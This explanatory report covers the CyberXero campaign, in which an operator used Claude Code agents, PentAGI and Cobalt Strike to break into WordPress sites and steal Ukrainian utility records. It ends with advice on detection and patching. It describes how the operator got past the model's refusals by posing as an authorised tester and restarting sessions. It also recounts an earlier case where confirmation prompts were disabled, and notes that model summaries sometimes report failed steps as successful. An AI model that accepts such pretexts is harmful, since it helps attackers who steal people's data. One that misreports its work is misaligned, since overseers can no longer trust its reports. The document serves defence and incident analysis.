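# The CyberXero break-ins: Claude Code and the theft of 628,000 Ukrainian records

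## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

The cybersecurity company SOCRadar gave the name CyberXero to a Russian-speaking seller of access to hacked computer systems. It published its findings on 6 October 2026, and *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) was among the specialist press reports that followed on 12 October. By SOCRadar's account, CyberXero copied more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations, including a company that heats homes in Kharkiv, and got into the administration pages of 429 websites in a single automated run. CyberXero used Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, for part of the work. SOCRadar also confirmed break-ins in Poland, China and the Netherlands. Its evidence came from an exposed directory, which is a folder on an internet server left open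 for anyone to read, usually by mistake. SOCRadar judged that the attacks were still going on when it published its findings.

### Selling the way in

SOCRadar classifies CyberXero as an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into systems and sells access to others. That access can be a stolen password, a working login to a company's remote-access service, or a hidden program on a web server that runs the buyer's commands. Buyers pay to skip the first stage of a break-in, which is slow and often fails.

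Many of the buyers are ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand money for the key. Kreza (2025), an analyst at the security company Darktrace, described ransomware as a trade increasingly divided among specialists. Brokers break in, others supply the "loaders" that put more malicious software on the hacked machine, and still others take over from there. A group called SocGholish, for example, hacks legitimate websites and shows their visitors fake browser updates. According to Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks malicious activity online, SocGholish has allegedly supplied access to Evil Corp, a Russian criminal group, and to others since at least 2018. Card-number thieves and fraudsters who want personal data also buy access, and a spy service could too.

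A broker may sell access without ever using it himself, mostly for commercial reasons. Selling brings in money sooner than extortion, which requires finding the important files, negotiating with the victim and laundering the payment. Those tasks take different skills from breaking in and draw more attention from the police. Automated scanning also finds more ways into systems than one crew could use.

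Weeks can pass between a break-in and any visible damage, and the person who does the damage may be connected to the intruder only by having bought access from him. A site owner who finds a strange program on the server but nothing else wrong may therefore still be at risk, because the intruder may not have sold the access yet.

CyberXero fits this type only loosely, since a pure broker would leave the data alone. *Утечка данных 628 тысяч украинцев* (Дунаев, 2026), a Russian-language article on the Ukrainian news site Glavpost, describes resale of access as CyberXero's apparent purpose, but adds that the researchers had found no sign of anyone selling or publishing the stolen database. Calling CyberXero a broker is therefore SOCRadar's interpretation of the operation's purpose and isn't based on a documented sale of the Ukrainian data.

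### A small shop's website

Most of the sites involved run on WordPress, free software for building and managing websites. More than 43% of all websites used it in June 2026, according to WordPress.org figures that Shadowserver cites. It is especially popular with individuals, community groups and small firms, and few of them have anyone whose job is security.

A potter who sells mugs online, for example, rents space on a web server, a computer that sends her pages to visitors, and installs WordPress there. WordPress alone gives her pages and a blog. For a shopping basket, card payments and a chat window, she adds plugins, which are packages of extra code, often from companies or volunteers she has never heard of. She runs the shop from its admin panel, the password-protected pages where she changes prices, reads orders, creates staff accounts and installs plugins.

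Her customers' details are stored in a database behind the site, and each entry in it is called a record. A customer with five orders might account for six records, one in the list of customers and five in the list of orders. The number of people affected may therefore be well below the 628,000 records stolen.

Plugins are a common weak point because their code generally runs with the same powers as the rest of the site. A mistake in the chat plugin can expose the customer database even if the potter keeps WordPress itself up to date. When researchers publish such a flaw, site owners learn what to fix, but attackers also learn what to look for. The Hacker News reported that CyberXero's attacks on WordPress sites relied on known flaws, including a pair nicknamed wp2shell and another in a plugin called Support Board.

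An intruder who reaches the potter's admin panel can do nearly everything she can. He can read her orders, or alter the checkout page so that it copies card numbers as customers type them. He can also leave a web shell, a small program on the web server that runs commands he sends over the internet and returns the results. The web shell does not depend on the original weakness, so even if the potter changes her password and updates the faulty plugin, it will remain until someone finds and removes it.

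That durability also makes a web shell easy to sell. Three months before the CyberXero findings, SOCRadar's *How WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed 1.4M WordPress Sites* (2026) described a different, Chinese-linked group that brokered access through web shells. That group had also exposed itself by leaving a server full of its tools, logs and target lists open for 22 days.

Exfiltration means copying data out of a victim's system. The originals stay in place, so nothing looks missing. An intruder could copy the potter's whole customer list, and she could still take orders as usual the next day.

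### How a coding tool differs from a chatbot

A chatbot takes in text and gives text back. If the potter's web developer asks one why the checkout page has stopped working, it suggests a fix. She then has to put the fix in the right file and test it herself. If it fails, she has to paste the error message into the chat and ask again.

Claude Code runs on the user's own computer and lets one of Anthropic's Claude models open files, write code and run commands there. The model generates a command, the tool runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which uses it to generate the next command. To fix a broken checkout page, for example, it might read the code, run a test, find the error, edit a line and run the test again. The developer can approve each step or let the tool continue alone. The model itself runs on servers operated by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners, so every cycle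 sends text from the developer's computer to those servers and returns a reply.

An AI model that carries out a task in this way, using tools over many steps, is called an agent. One person can run several agents at once and give each its own job. CyberXero's setup had 51. Specialised agents are often the same model given different written instructions, so these were not necessarily 51 different AI systems.

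The cycle works just as well when the commands target someone else's computers. In a 2025 report on misuse of its models, Anthropic described an extortionist who had Claude Code scan thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which employees reach a company's network from outside, to find vulnerable ones. The extortionist had also disabled the confirmations that would have interrupted the work. Claude Code did the scanning itself rather than just explaining how to write a scanner, as a chatbot could have, and the results fed into the next stage of the attack. CyberXero's misuse of Claude Code a year later was therefore of a known kind.

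Anthropic trains its models to decline requests they judge harmful, which is called a refusal. Hacking requests are hard to judge because penetration testing, which is lawful, looks almost identical to a criminal attack. In a penetration test, a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Testers scan for the same flaws as thieves, often with the same software. The difference is the owner's consent, which isn't visible in a command, so a model often has little to go on except what the user tells it.

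In the CyberXero case, the model refused malicious tasks several times, such as installing a backdoor (a hidden way back into a system), according to Дунаев. CyberXero got around refusals partly by presenting the break-ins as authorised tests of its own systems, The Hacker News reported. CyberXero also used two tools designed for security testing. Cobalt Strike is commercial software for simulating attacks, which criminals have misused for years. PentAGI is a freely available AI agent that runs penetration tests by itself, and CyberXero connected it to Cobalt Strike. PentAGI ran separately from Claude Code, on a different machine.

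### The global campaign and the Ukrainian campaign

SOCRadar found two operations running side by side. The global campaign used automated attacks on WordPress sites and online shops in many countries to gain access and payment data. It was opportunistic, targeting sites because they ran software with a flaw that CyberXero could exploit, regardless of who owned them.

In the Ukrainian campaign, CyberXero picked its targets, which were energy companies and other essential services. SOCRadar called this campaign "curated" and "manual". CyberXero did long reconnaissance (studying a target before and during an attack), then tried to get in manually. Besides the four organisations that lost data, CyberXero studied seven energy and utility companies where SOCRadar had not confirmed a break-in, according to Дунаев.

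The figures for speed and scale come from an automated scan. The 628,000 records come from four organisations in Ukraine, where, according to SOCRadar, CyberXero worked largely by hand, though AI may well have helped there too. *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (Paganini, 2026) puts the two best-known numbers in one phrase, although they measure different things. A reader could wrongly conclude that a swarm of agents emptied Ukrainian databases by itself.

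CyberXero could also be confused with a group that Anthropic reported a month earlier, because the two cases share a country, a language and an AI model. Those similarities don't make them the same operation. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) recounts that the earlier group used Claude to spy on Ukrainian government agencies and makers of military drones, along with organisations elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic said its identification of the group was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking operation that the United States and Britain have tied to Russian foreign intelligence. SOCRadar, by contrast, describes CyberXero as motivated by money.

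### Timeline

- July 2026: CyberXero is active by this month at the latest. SOCRadar's estimate is "at least since July", so the first break-ins may be older.
- 6 October 2026: SOCRadar publishes its report. The date comes from Дунаев, and it agrees with The Hacker News, which on 12 October placed the report in the previous week.
- 12 October 2026: The story spreads. Paganini covers it on the site Security Affairs, as do The Hacker News and Jungco (2026), in *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Ukraine Data Theft*, an article for European security teams. The Ukrainian outlets DOU and dev.ua publish detailed accounts the same day.
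- 13 October 2026: Дунаев reports that neither the affected companies nor Ukraine's cybersecurity agencies have commented publicly on the theft. Some Ukrainian media have by now put names to two of the energy companies that CyberXero studied, without official confirmation from either.

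## How SOCRadar found the operation and whom it blames

Almost everything publicly known about CyberXero comes from one folder on one server, which SOCRadar found open to the internet and analysed. The Hacker News reported that the folder was the live working directory of a Linux computer, so the attacker was still using it. It held logs of AI sessions, scripts, toolkits for exploiting known flaws, reconnaissance results, settings for the AI agents, and data copied from victims. These kinds of files vary considerably in what they can prove.

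Attackers fairly often leave folders open to the internet. An intruder usually needs the hacked server to download his tools, and a quick way to make them available is to run a simple file server on a machine he controls. If he starts it in the wrong folder or forgets to turn it off, anyone who visits the address can see a list of the folder's contents. Security companies scan the internet for such lists. CyberXero also left a folder open, though perhaps in a different way.

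Two similar cases came to light in this way. *Access for Sale*, by the security company CloudSEK, describes the exposed server of an access broker with links to Russia. *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026), an article from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes how Gambit Security traced a thief of payment card data who had left his servers open. Researchers therefore know most about careless attackers, and a more careful one with the same tools might leave nothing to find.

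### What the files can prove

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's own computer, including the user's instructions, the model's replies, the commands the tool ran and their output. These transcripts are unusually good evidence for an investigator because they record what the user asked for as well as what was done. If the operator asks for a way into a named company, and the transcript then shows a command aimed at that company's server and the server's response, there is little doubt about his intent.

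A transcript does not identify the person at the keyboard, though. The model's own summary of a step does not prove that the step worked, since such summaries sometimes describe failed steps as successful, so the target's output is better evidence. CyberXero restarted sessions to get past refusals, according to The Hacker News, so a single log may cover only a fragment of an attack. It would also omit any commands that the operator typed himself in another window, which matters because SOCRadar describes the campaign as manual.

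Investigators with complete logs can count an attacker's scripts, prompts and commands. After a breach of Mexican government agencies that ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, Gambit Security recovered more than 400 attack scripts and found that the attacker had written over 1,000 prompts. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability* adds that Claude Code generated and executed roughly 75% of the commands run remotely on the victims' machines. A similar percentage for the Ukrainian thefts would tell readers much more about AI's part in them than the number of agents does.

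The scripts, which are files of commands that a computer runs in order, and the exploitation toolkits show what CyberXero was equipped to do. They don't show that he wrote them or ran every one, because criminals copy one another's code and many people have the same toolkits. Some scripts also contained plain-text tokens, which could matter more than the code. A token is a string of characters that a program presents to an online service in place of a password, and each one belongs to an account. The service may have records of who paid for that account and where the user connected from. A security company usually can't get those records, but the police can ask for them.

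The reconnaissance results record which systems CyberXero examined and how those systems responded. A company can appear in them without anyone having broken in, so SOCRadar does not count the seven other energy and utility companies as victims. The files are still a warning for those companies, since reconnaissance normally comes before an attempted break-in.

Agent settings describe what each agent is for and which tools it may use, and they show how the operator meant to divide the work. An agent can have settings without ever having run, so only the session logs can show how many of the 51 agents did anything and what they did.

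The copied data is the strongest evidence that a theft took place, but it is weaker evidence of who committed it. Stolen databases circulate among criminals for years, and CyberXero could in principle have bought one and stored it in his folder. To rule that out, an investigator checks the newest entries in the copy, which give the earliest possible date of the theft. The investigator also searches the logs for the commands that extracted the data and asks the organisation whether the copy matches its own database. The Hacker News calls the thefts at the four Ukrainian organisations "confirmed". A match between the logs and the data could justify that word, but it would be weaker confirmation than an acknowledgement from the organisations.

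Forging this collection would be much harder than forging a single log, because it contains a long run of logs along with scripts, scan results and databases that all agree with one another. The forger would also need real stolen records. The folder was still in use when SOCRadar found it, which makes it less likely that someone staged the collection. SOCRadar's interpretation of the files is therefore more open to doubt than their authenticity.

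### Where the 429 and the 628,000 come from

The figure of 429 admin panels comes from one automated run against 4,708 targets and counts what the attacker's software recorded as successes. Such software usually judges success by how a site responds, so an unusual login page, or a decoy site that defenders have set up to attract intruders, can produce a false success. SOCRadar could not log in to all 429 sites to check, because that would be unauthorised access. The count may still be close to right, and the total for the whole campaign could be higher because the figure covers only one run.

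The panels belonged to WordPress sites, so the run was almost certainly part of the global campaign. It is less clear which tool performed it. The Hacker News lists scanning among the jobs CyberXero gave to Claude Code, but it also lists a separate machine for finding targets. An ordinary script can work through thousands of sites without an AI model, even if a model helped write it.

It is less clear which operation stole the 628,000 records. The Hacker News mentions them directly after describing the attacks on WordPress sites, but attributes them only to "the campaign". It also lists a heating provider in Kharkiv among the targets of the targeted Ukrainian campaign, and the Ukrainian-language article *Витік даних 628 тис. українців* (Пушкар, 2026) attributes to SOCRadar a figure of 564,000 subscribers of a Kharkiv heating network. If these are the same company and each subscriber is one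 record, about nine in ten of the stolen records came from the targeted campaign. The other 64,000 or so could have come from either operation.

SOCRadar calls those thefts "manual," which means the automated run that reached 429 websites did not also collect the 628,000 records. A person choosing the targets and directing each step could still have used AI. In this operation Claude Code was used for, among other things, reconnaissance and post-exploitation, the work an intruder does once inside, such as finding valuable data and copying it.

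In the summary beneath his headline, Paganini writes that the stolen material included sensitive data from energy infrastructure. The largest known part is a list of heating customers, which is sensitive mainly for the people on it, but his wording could also lead some readers to imagine plans of power stations.

### Eight machines

CyberXero spread the work over eight machines, or nodes. The Hacker News describes most of them by their jobs:

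- The Linux workstation was the operator's main computer. Claude Code ran there, and the open folder belonged to it.
- A provisioning server prepares other machines for use by installing the software they need.
- A scanner looked for targets.
- Payload staging servers store malicious programs until a hacked machine downloads them.
- "Monetization infrastructure" exists to turn access or data into money.

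There was also a Cobalt Strike team server, presumably one of the eight. An attacker uses a team server to control all the machines running Cobalt Strike's hidden program. This server also ran PentAGI.

One person can run all eight machines, since servers are cheap to rent and software can set them up automatically. Dividing the jobs among them makes the operation harder to stop. Blocking the scanner's address does not affect the server that controls programs already inside a site owner's network, and the operator can use the provisioning server to replace a blocked machine quickly. The card thief whom Gambit Security exposed kept creating new servers after the discovery, InternetUA reported, citing Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and carries their traffic. Closing the exposed folder would probably not have been enough to end CyberXero's attacks either.

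The folder came from the workstation, and SOCRadar may have learned of the other machines largely through addresses, settings and tokens stored there. If so, its description of them is less direct than its description of the workstation. This matters most for the monetisation servers, which bear on the motive. A site offering logins for sale would be strong evidence that the attacker was an access broker, while a program for testing stolen cards would be equally strong evidence that he was after money but used the access himself.

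### The profile

SOCRadar says CyberXero speaks Russian, is motivated by money, sells access and has been active since at least July 2026. It bases these claims on different kinds of evidence.

The July start date is probably the most secure finding, because session logs and files carry timestamps. A person can change a file's timestamp, and copying the file can reset it, but a false start date would have to be consistent with everything else in the folder. The date also fits outside reporting, since The Hacker News was already describing a rise that month in attacks through wp2shell, one of the WordPress weaknesses that CyberXero used.

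As evidence of a financial motive, SOCRadar can cite the design of the global campaign, which targeted access and payment data, and the machines for monetisation. Criminals without such a motive would have less use for card numbers. The campaign's design also fits the label of broker but doesn't prove it.

The claim about the operator's language most likely comes from the session logs, which preserve what he typed. Comments in his scripts could also support it, although he may have copied them along with someone else's code. The one instruction to the AI that The Hacker News quotes is in English, but it may be a translation, and many Russian speakers write to AI models in English.

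Analysts commonly attach a confidence level, such as low, moderate or high, to a judgement about who is behind an attack. News outlets can lose these levels when they condense a technical report. The Hacker News preserves some of this distinction by writing that SOCRadar "assessed" when the activity began but that the thefts are "confirmed". Anyone acting on the profile, for example by naming CyberXero in a warning to customers, should check SOCRadar's own report for the confidence level of each part.

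CyberXero is SOCRadar's code name for a set of activity. Other researchers can use the name to link new findings to that activity. It can cover one person, several people sharing a server, or people who came and went over the summer.

### Why speaking Russian settles little

Millions of people in Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and other countries speak Russian as a first language, including many residents of Kharkiv. Russian is also common on criminal forums, where people who learned it later in life use it to buy and sell. An operator who speaks Russian might therefore live in Russia, in the country he is attacking, or elsewhere. AI has also made language a slightly weaker clue, because anyone can now have a model write fluent Russian comments in a script.

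Nationality would not show who sponsored the attacks, either, since a Russian citizen could rob a Ukrainian company for personal gain and a foreigner could work for a Russian agency. Evidence of sponsorship would have to be something like payments, instructions, shared servers, or stolen material in a government's possession. SOCRadar's description, "Russian-speaking", is a much weaker claim than even Anthropic's cautious link between its own earlier case and Midnight Blizzard, and it is not equivalent to "Russian" or "Russia-linked".

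### A criminal, a state, or a criminal with a state for a customer

The worldwide sweep of WordPress sites looks like ordinary crime. An intelligence service might well hack organisations in Poland, China and the Netherlands, the other countries with confirmed break-ins, but it would be odd for it to collect customers' card numbers from small online shops.

Criminals have attacked Ukrainian organisations for money throughout the war. Recorded Future (2023), a company that sells threat intelligence, found that just after the 2022 invasion, most criminal and hacktivist attacks outside government control hit Russian and Belarusian targets in retaliation. It also found opportunists who broke into Russian, Belarusian and Ukrainian organisations and sold the data or the access. Such a thief would have reason to steal a heating company's customer list, because fraudsters can use it to make convincing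 calls about bills.

The choice of energy companies is the main reason to suspect a state. Saboteurs have targeted Ukraine's power and heating systems for a decade. On 23 December 2015, hackers attacked three electricity distribution centres in western Ukraine and cut power to more than 230,000 residents. Ukraine blamed Russia, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA agreed in July 2021, according to a chronology by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. In January 2024, a malicious program called FrostyGoop sent commands to heating controllers in Lviv and cut off heating to more than 600 buildings. Wypior and Sulwiński, in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict and Cybercrime*, describe this as the first attack of its kind in wartime. Somebody has now patiently studied Ukrainian utilities and been inside a heating company in Kharkiv, a city close to the front, which is alarming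 given this history, whatever his motive.

The effort is also hard to explain by money alone. Long reconnaissance and manual break-ins take time, while the automated campaign gave the operator access to hundreds of sites with very little work. A purely commercial operator might still focus on Ukrainian utilities, because a login to an energy company could sell for far more than a login to a small shop. But an obvious reason for a buyer to pay that much is to spy on the company or damage it.

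Stealing customer records falls well short of sabotage. The attacks of 2015 and 2024 worked through the systems that control substations and heating. Customer databases normally sit on office computers, and an intruder who has copied one may have no route to the controllers. Searches in the session logs for control systems, network diagrams or engineers' passwords would considerably strengthen the case for a state customer, while a request for customers' phone numbers and payment histories would point to fraud.

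A broker can help a state without working for it. An agency can buy access through an intermediary, in which case the broker may never know who the customer was. It can also order access to particular companies, and a hand-picked list of energy targets would fit such an order. Or it may let a useful criminal operate undisturbed. Recorded Future (2023) judged that Russia's actions against cybercriminals were probably meant to undercut claims that the state cooperated with them, and that they gave it more room for deniability. Buying from a criminal also makes the state's role easier to deny, because investigators who trace the break-in will find an actual criminal.

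The nearest precedent is the broker whose server CloudSEK examined. He broke into schools, hospitals, banks and government bodies in more than a dozen countries, and in several confirmed cases ransomware groups claimed the same organisations within weeks. CloudSEK inferred that he supplied the access and others carried out the extortion. He later stole source code from Ukrainian defence and aerospace companies and gathered pictures from thousands of exposed cameras. According to CloudSEK, these methods closely matched those in an advisory from the Dutch intelligence services. One operator can therefore plausibly both supply criminals with access and gather intelligence. The stolen data differs between the two cases, however, since a list of half a million utility customers is far more useful to ordinary criminals than camera pictures from a country at war.

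Groups in the war have also passed access to one another. The Hacker News' *Russia-Linked Hackers Used New Mesh Network Backdoor in Destructive Ukraine Attack* (2026) describes how the Russian military hacking group Sandworm wiped a Ukrainian logistics company's systems in September 2025, after another group, UAC-0099, had broken in and installed a backdoor. The access was not necessarily sold, and the case is not evidence about CyberXero. Still, calling an intruder "criminal" should not reassure a utility, because the person who uses the access may have quite different aims from the person who obtained it.

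On the public evidence, SOCRadar's reading is the more likely one for the operation as a whole. The global campaign makes sense as a business but little sense as espionage. The Ukrainian campaign fits a criminal with a valuable speciality about as well as it fits one filling a customer's order. The profile isn't enough to tell which, but later events might be. If ransomware groups start to name CyberXero's victims as their own, as they did with the victims of CloudSEK's broker, that would support calling CyberXero an access broker. If one of the utilities is sabotaged, investigators would have a reason to look for a state customer.

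### Who has checked SOCRadar's account

Many outlets have covered CyberXero, but the articles by The Hacker News, Paganini, Пушкар and others repeat SOCRadar's findings, so they count as one source. Independent confirmation would have to come from somebody with separate evidence, such as the four Ukrainian organisations, CERT-UA (the government team that responds to cyberattacks in Ukraine), the company that rented out the servers, or any other security firm that copied the folder while it was open.

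Дунаев noted on 13 October that the victims and Ukraine's cybersecurity agencies had been silent. Only a week had passed by then, so their silence is weak evidence either way. A company may need longer to find out what it lost, and a utility in wartime has good reasons to keep quiet about weak points while it repairs them.

Gambit Security's case against the card thief had a second source, Cloudflare. Gambit reported that he had attacked up to 100 companies between 10 and 15 September 2026, compromised at least 27 of them and obtained more than 600,000 card records. It notified the companies and worked with Cloudflare and Shadowserver to block his servers. InternetUA also had a statement from Cloudflare, which could see the traffic for itself, describing how he then set up new ones. This supports Gambit's claim that the operation existed and was still running. It does not confirm the number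 of stolen cards, which would take evidence from the shops or the banks.

Anthropic may be able to confirm the use of Claude Code by matching SOCRadar's logs to an account. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that overlaps with CyberXero's known activity. But the report appeared in September, before SOCRadar had published the name "CyberXero", so any account of the same operation would use a different label. Searching the report for the name therefore cannot confirm or rule out a match.

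Outsiders would struggle to repeat SOCRadar's analysis in full, because publishing the folder would expose the stolen records again, along with working tokens and details of sites that may still be open to attack. SOCRadar could let others test the claims about how the thefts happened by showing the files privately to CERT-UA or the victims, or by releasing redacted extracts from the logs.

SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, also sells warnings about attackers and leaked data, and its research posts double as advertising. Its post about the Mexican breach, *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), appears beneath offers of a free report and a free start with its product. That post retells other researchers' findings, so a security company's post about an attack doesn't always reflect its own investigation. SOCRadar did the original work on CyberXero.

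This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about what SOCRadar emphasized, since it chose which findings to put first, and a memorable code name, a large number and a well-known AI product all attract readers. It is a weaker reason to doubt the basic facts, because a Ukrainian utility could publicly contradict a false claim about its own database, and the mistake would hurt a company that sells reliable information. SOCRadar runs less risk of being contradicted when it describes CyberXero's motives, because the people who know them best are CyberXero and any buyers.

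## The WordPress break-ins, and how to check a site

CyberXero's global campaign used publicly known flaws that software updates fix, but updating does not remove a web shell already on the server.

### The flaws

The two flaws called wp2shell are in WordPress itself, so a site could be vulnerable even with no plugins. Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber discovered them. AI helped find the flaws and then helped attackers exploit them, according to *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* (Constantin, 2026).

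One of the two, CVE-2026-60137, is an SQL injection, in which an attacker sends text that the site mistakenly passes to its database as part of a command. The other, CVE-2026-63030, affects the part of WordPress that answers requests from other programs. It accepts several requests in one bundle, and an error in handling them lets a request avoid a check. *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), by Wordfence, which sells WordPress security software, explains that the two flaws together let a stranger create an administrator account without logging in and then run code on the server. The University of Toronto's *CanSSOC advisory*, a warning for Canadian universities, gives CVE-2026-63030 a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and the SQL injection 5.9.

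The third flaw known to have been used in the CyberXero break-ins, CVE-2026-4815, is an SQL injection in Support Board, a plugin that adds a chat window. Version 3.7.8 fixes it, according to Koudal's *WordPress security warnings*, a page run by the maker of a WordPress security plugin. WordPress (2026) dates the first fix for its own software, version 7.0.2, to 17 July, and Wordfence gives the same date for the fixes to older versions.

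| Software | What an attacker could use | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| WordPress 7.0 | Both wp2shell flaws, allowing a full takeover | 7.0.2 (17 July 2026) |
| WordPress 6.9 | Both wp2shell flaws, allowing a full takeover | 6.9.5 (17 July 2026) |
| WordPress 6.8 | The SQL injection only | 6.8.6 (17 July 2026) |
| WordPress before 6.8 | Neither wp2shell flaw | None needed for wp2shell |
| Support Board | CVE-2026-4815 | 3.7.8 |

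The July versions of WordPress are no longer safe. WP Security Ninja lists several serious WordPress flaws since then, including a critical one that version 7.1.2 fixed on 22 September. On 18 November, WordPress released version 7.1.5 and told site owners to update immediately (WordPress, 2026). One of the flaws it fixed lets someone without a login gain extra permissions on a site and possibly run code there (Koudal, 2026, *WordPress 7.1.5 security release*).

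Koudal writes that CyberXero also used password spraying, trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Software updates don't protect a site from this if its administrator has a weak password.

### 4,708 targets, 429 panels, 32 web shells

In the one automated run with public figures, CyberXero's software scanned 4,708 targets and recorded access to 429 admin panels, about 9%. It then placed 32 web shells in 61 seconds. AI agents did some of the campaign's scanning.

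The 9% is not an estimate of how many WordPress sites are vulnerable. CyberXero's scanner may already have discarded sites that looked secure.

At most about one in thirteen of the 429 panels received a web shell in that minute. At the same pace, the software could have put a shell on all 429 sites in under 14 minutes. Server settings may have blocked the others, or the operator may have wanted shells only on certain sites. On nearly 400 sites, the intruder had a way into the admin panel but, as far as the public figures show, no web shell. An owner who looks only for malicious files would miss that kind of break-in.

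SOCRadar confirmed compromises in Ukraine, Poland, China and the Netherlands. The Hacker News doesn't give the number or names of the victims in the last three countries, or link them to this run. The list covers only break-ins SOCRadar could confirm, so sites in other countries could also have been compromised.

### Why weekly updates are too slow

At one shell every two seconds, nobody can step in after a break-in before the shell is planted. But an owner can control how long the site stays vulnerable after a fix comes out.

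WordPress published the wp2shell fixes on a Friday. Wordfence saw the first probes that resembled an attack at 23:29 UTC that day, and the first clear attempt at SQL injection 13 minutes later. Working attack code circulated over the weekend. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild*, which draws on a network of internet sensors, puts the time from patch to mass exploitation at under 48 hours. If the potter with the online mug shop updated her site every Monday morning, which is diligent by most standards, she would still have been too late to avoid the first wave.

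A site that is updated weekly stays exposed to a newly fixed flaw for three and a half days on average, and for seven at worst. Attackers may need less than a day to exploit it. In another case that SOCRadar investigated, the attack code for a plugin flaw was dated the day the flaw was publicly disclosed.

Most early attackers did not get far, or did not try to. Of the 241 internet addresses that ELLIO saw attacking, 190 sent an injection and 33 went on to extract data. Two tried to create an administrator, and one tried to plant a web shell. These numbers could understate the danger, because attackers may abandon a sensor sooner than a real site. Even so, a suspicious request in a site's logs is weak evidence of a break-in.

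Automatic updates are the practical choice for a small site. WordPress considered wp2shell serious enough to force the update on affected sites, which probably protected many owners who had never heard of it. Forced updates can fail, however, for example if the host has locked the files. Plugins need to be checked separately, because those bought directly from a developer may not appear in WordPress's usual list of updates. Automatic updates sometimes break a page, but a shop with a recent backup can recover from that more easily than from a stolen customer list.

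A firewall can help until a site is updated, but owners should check what theirs covers. Wordfence gave paying customers a rule against wp2shell on the day of the patch and scheduled it for free users 30 days later, on 16 August. For owners who could not update at once, California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, suggested temporarily blocking the vulnerable kind of request from anyone who had not logged in (*CSIC Cyber Advisory Chained Vulnerabilities Impacting WordPress Core*). Taking a site offline for a few hours is also reasonable. The Canadian government warned in November that it might do this with some of its public pages while it installed patches, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

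### Two larger operations from July

SOCRadar described two other attacks on WordPress sites in July 2026, and both were far bigger than the CyberXero run.

The Chinese-linked group behind WP-SHELLSTORM had a list of more than 1.4 million targets, and SOCRadar confirmed over 5,700 active web shells. Another research group, Ctrl-Alt-Intel, counted about 25,195 compromised sites after removing duplicates, according to eSecurity Planet's *WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed*. These totals are about 0.4% and 1.8% of the targets, and they differ partly because a site can be compromised without having a shell that still works. CyberXero's 32 web shells amount to a similar share of its targets, 0.7%. Its 9% figure is higher because it counts admin panels.

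These averages also combine very different success rates for different flaws. The WP-SHELLSTORM group got more than 17,000 shells from some 45,000 targets through a flaw in Breeze, a caching plugin, but only 77 from more than 560,000 targets through a flaw in an add-on for Joomla, a rival to WordPress. The overall odds are therefore a poor guide to the risk to a given site, which depends mostly on whether its own software has an unpatched flaw.

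The other operation collected passwords. SOCRadar's *WP Botnet Master* (2026) describes a botnet, a group of machines under one person's control, that scanned 272 million sites and guessed about 2.1 million administrator credentials on 606,591 domains. The username "admin" with the password "admin" worked on 10,548 of those domains. SOCRadar traced the botnet to a student on a paid course in AI-assisted WordPress hacking, so the scale of the operation doesn't necessarily reflect great skill.

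SOCRadar found only 137 active web shells in that operation, so hundreds of thousands of sites had nothing for a malware scanner to detect, even though someone else had a working password. The same may be true of CyberXero's panels without shells.

### The December guidance on AI attack frameworks

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November and prepared with help from Canada's cybersecurity centre, covers software in which AI agents automate parts of an attack. Its five named examples include PentAGI, which CyberXero connected to Cobalt Strike. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at American government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies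 were involved.

CISA's main point is that attackers using these frameworks rely on the same techniques and exploit the same flaws as before, but can work faster and go after more organisations. CyberXero's WordPress campaign fits that description well, since it combined published flaws with common passwords and web shells. Site owners therefore need to apply the usual defences more quickly and consistently, but don't need a special one against AI.

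Much of the alert assumes an organisation with its own security staff, but several points also apply to a mug shop. The potter can delete plugins she doesn't use and give administrator rights only to people who need them. She can turn on multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. CISA prefers kinds that a fake login page cannot capture, such as a passkey or a hardware key. It also recommends storing a system's logs elsewhere and treating a disabled security tool as a possible sign of attack. The web shell in the password botnet disabled several well-known security plugins by renaming their folders.

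Italy's cybersecurity agency reported observing attacks in which AI agents sometimes wrote malicious code on the spot to get past security tools, according to Otto. A scanner that works by recognising known malicious files would have no match for such code.

### Checking and cleaning a site

The procedure below suits any site that ran vulnerable software after 17 July, or whose administrators had weak or reused passwords. The job is often hard, though most of the published advice comes from companies that sell scanners or clean-up services and have a reason to make it sound that way. An owner who finds a web shell and has no technical help should probably call the hosting company or pay a specialist.

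1. Establish which version the site runs, and since when. The admin panel gives the version on its Updates page. WordPress normally emails the administrator after an automatic update, and the host may be able to date the change from the files. A site that was still on an unpatched 6.9 or 7.0 on the evening of 17 July was open to a full takeover until it updated, even if that was only overnight. Owners often see a current version number and stop there. It tells them that the flaw has gone, and nothing about who used it first.

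2. Look for administrators, plugins and files that don't belong. According to Koudal, CyberXero left behind an administrator account whose name began with "wp2_" followed by eight random characters, and a web shell installed as an active plugin. An intruder can easily change a name, so every unfamiliar administrator needs an explanation. The technician should also compare WordPress's own files with the official copies and look for program files in folders meant for images. Mishcon de Reya's *Critical WordPress vulnerabilities drive active global exploitation*, by a London law firm, adds the cache folder, where researchers have found shells with random names.

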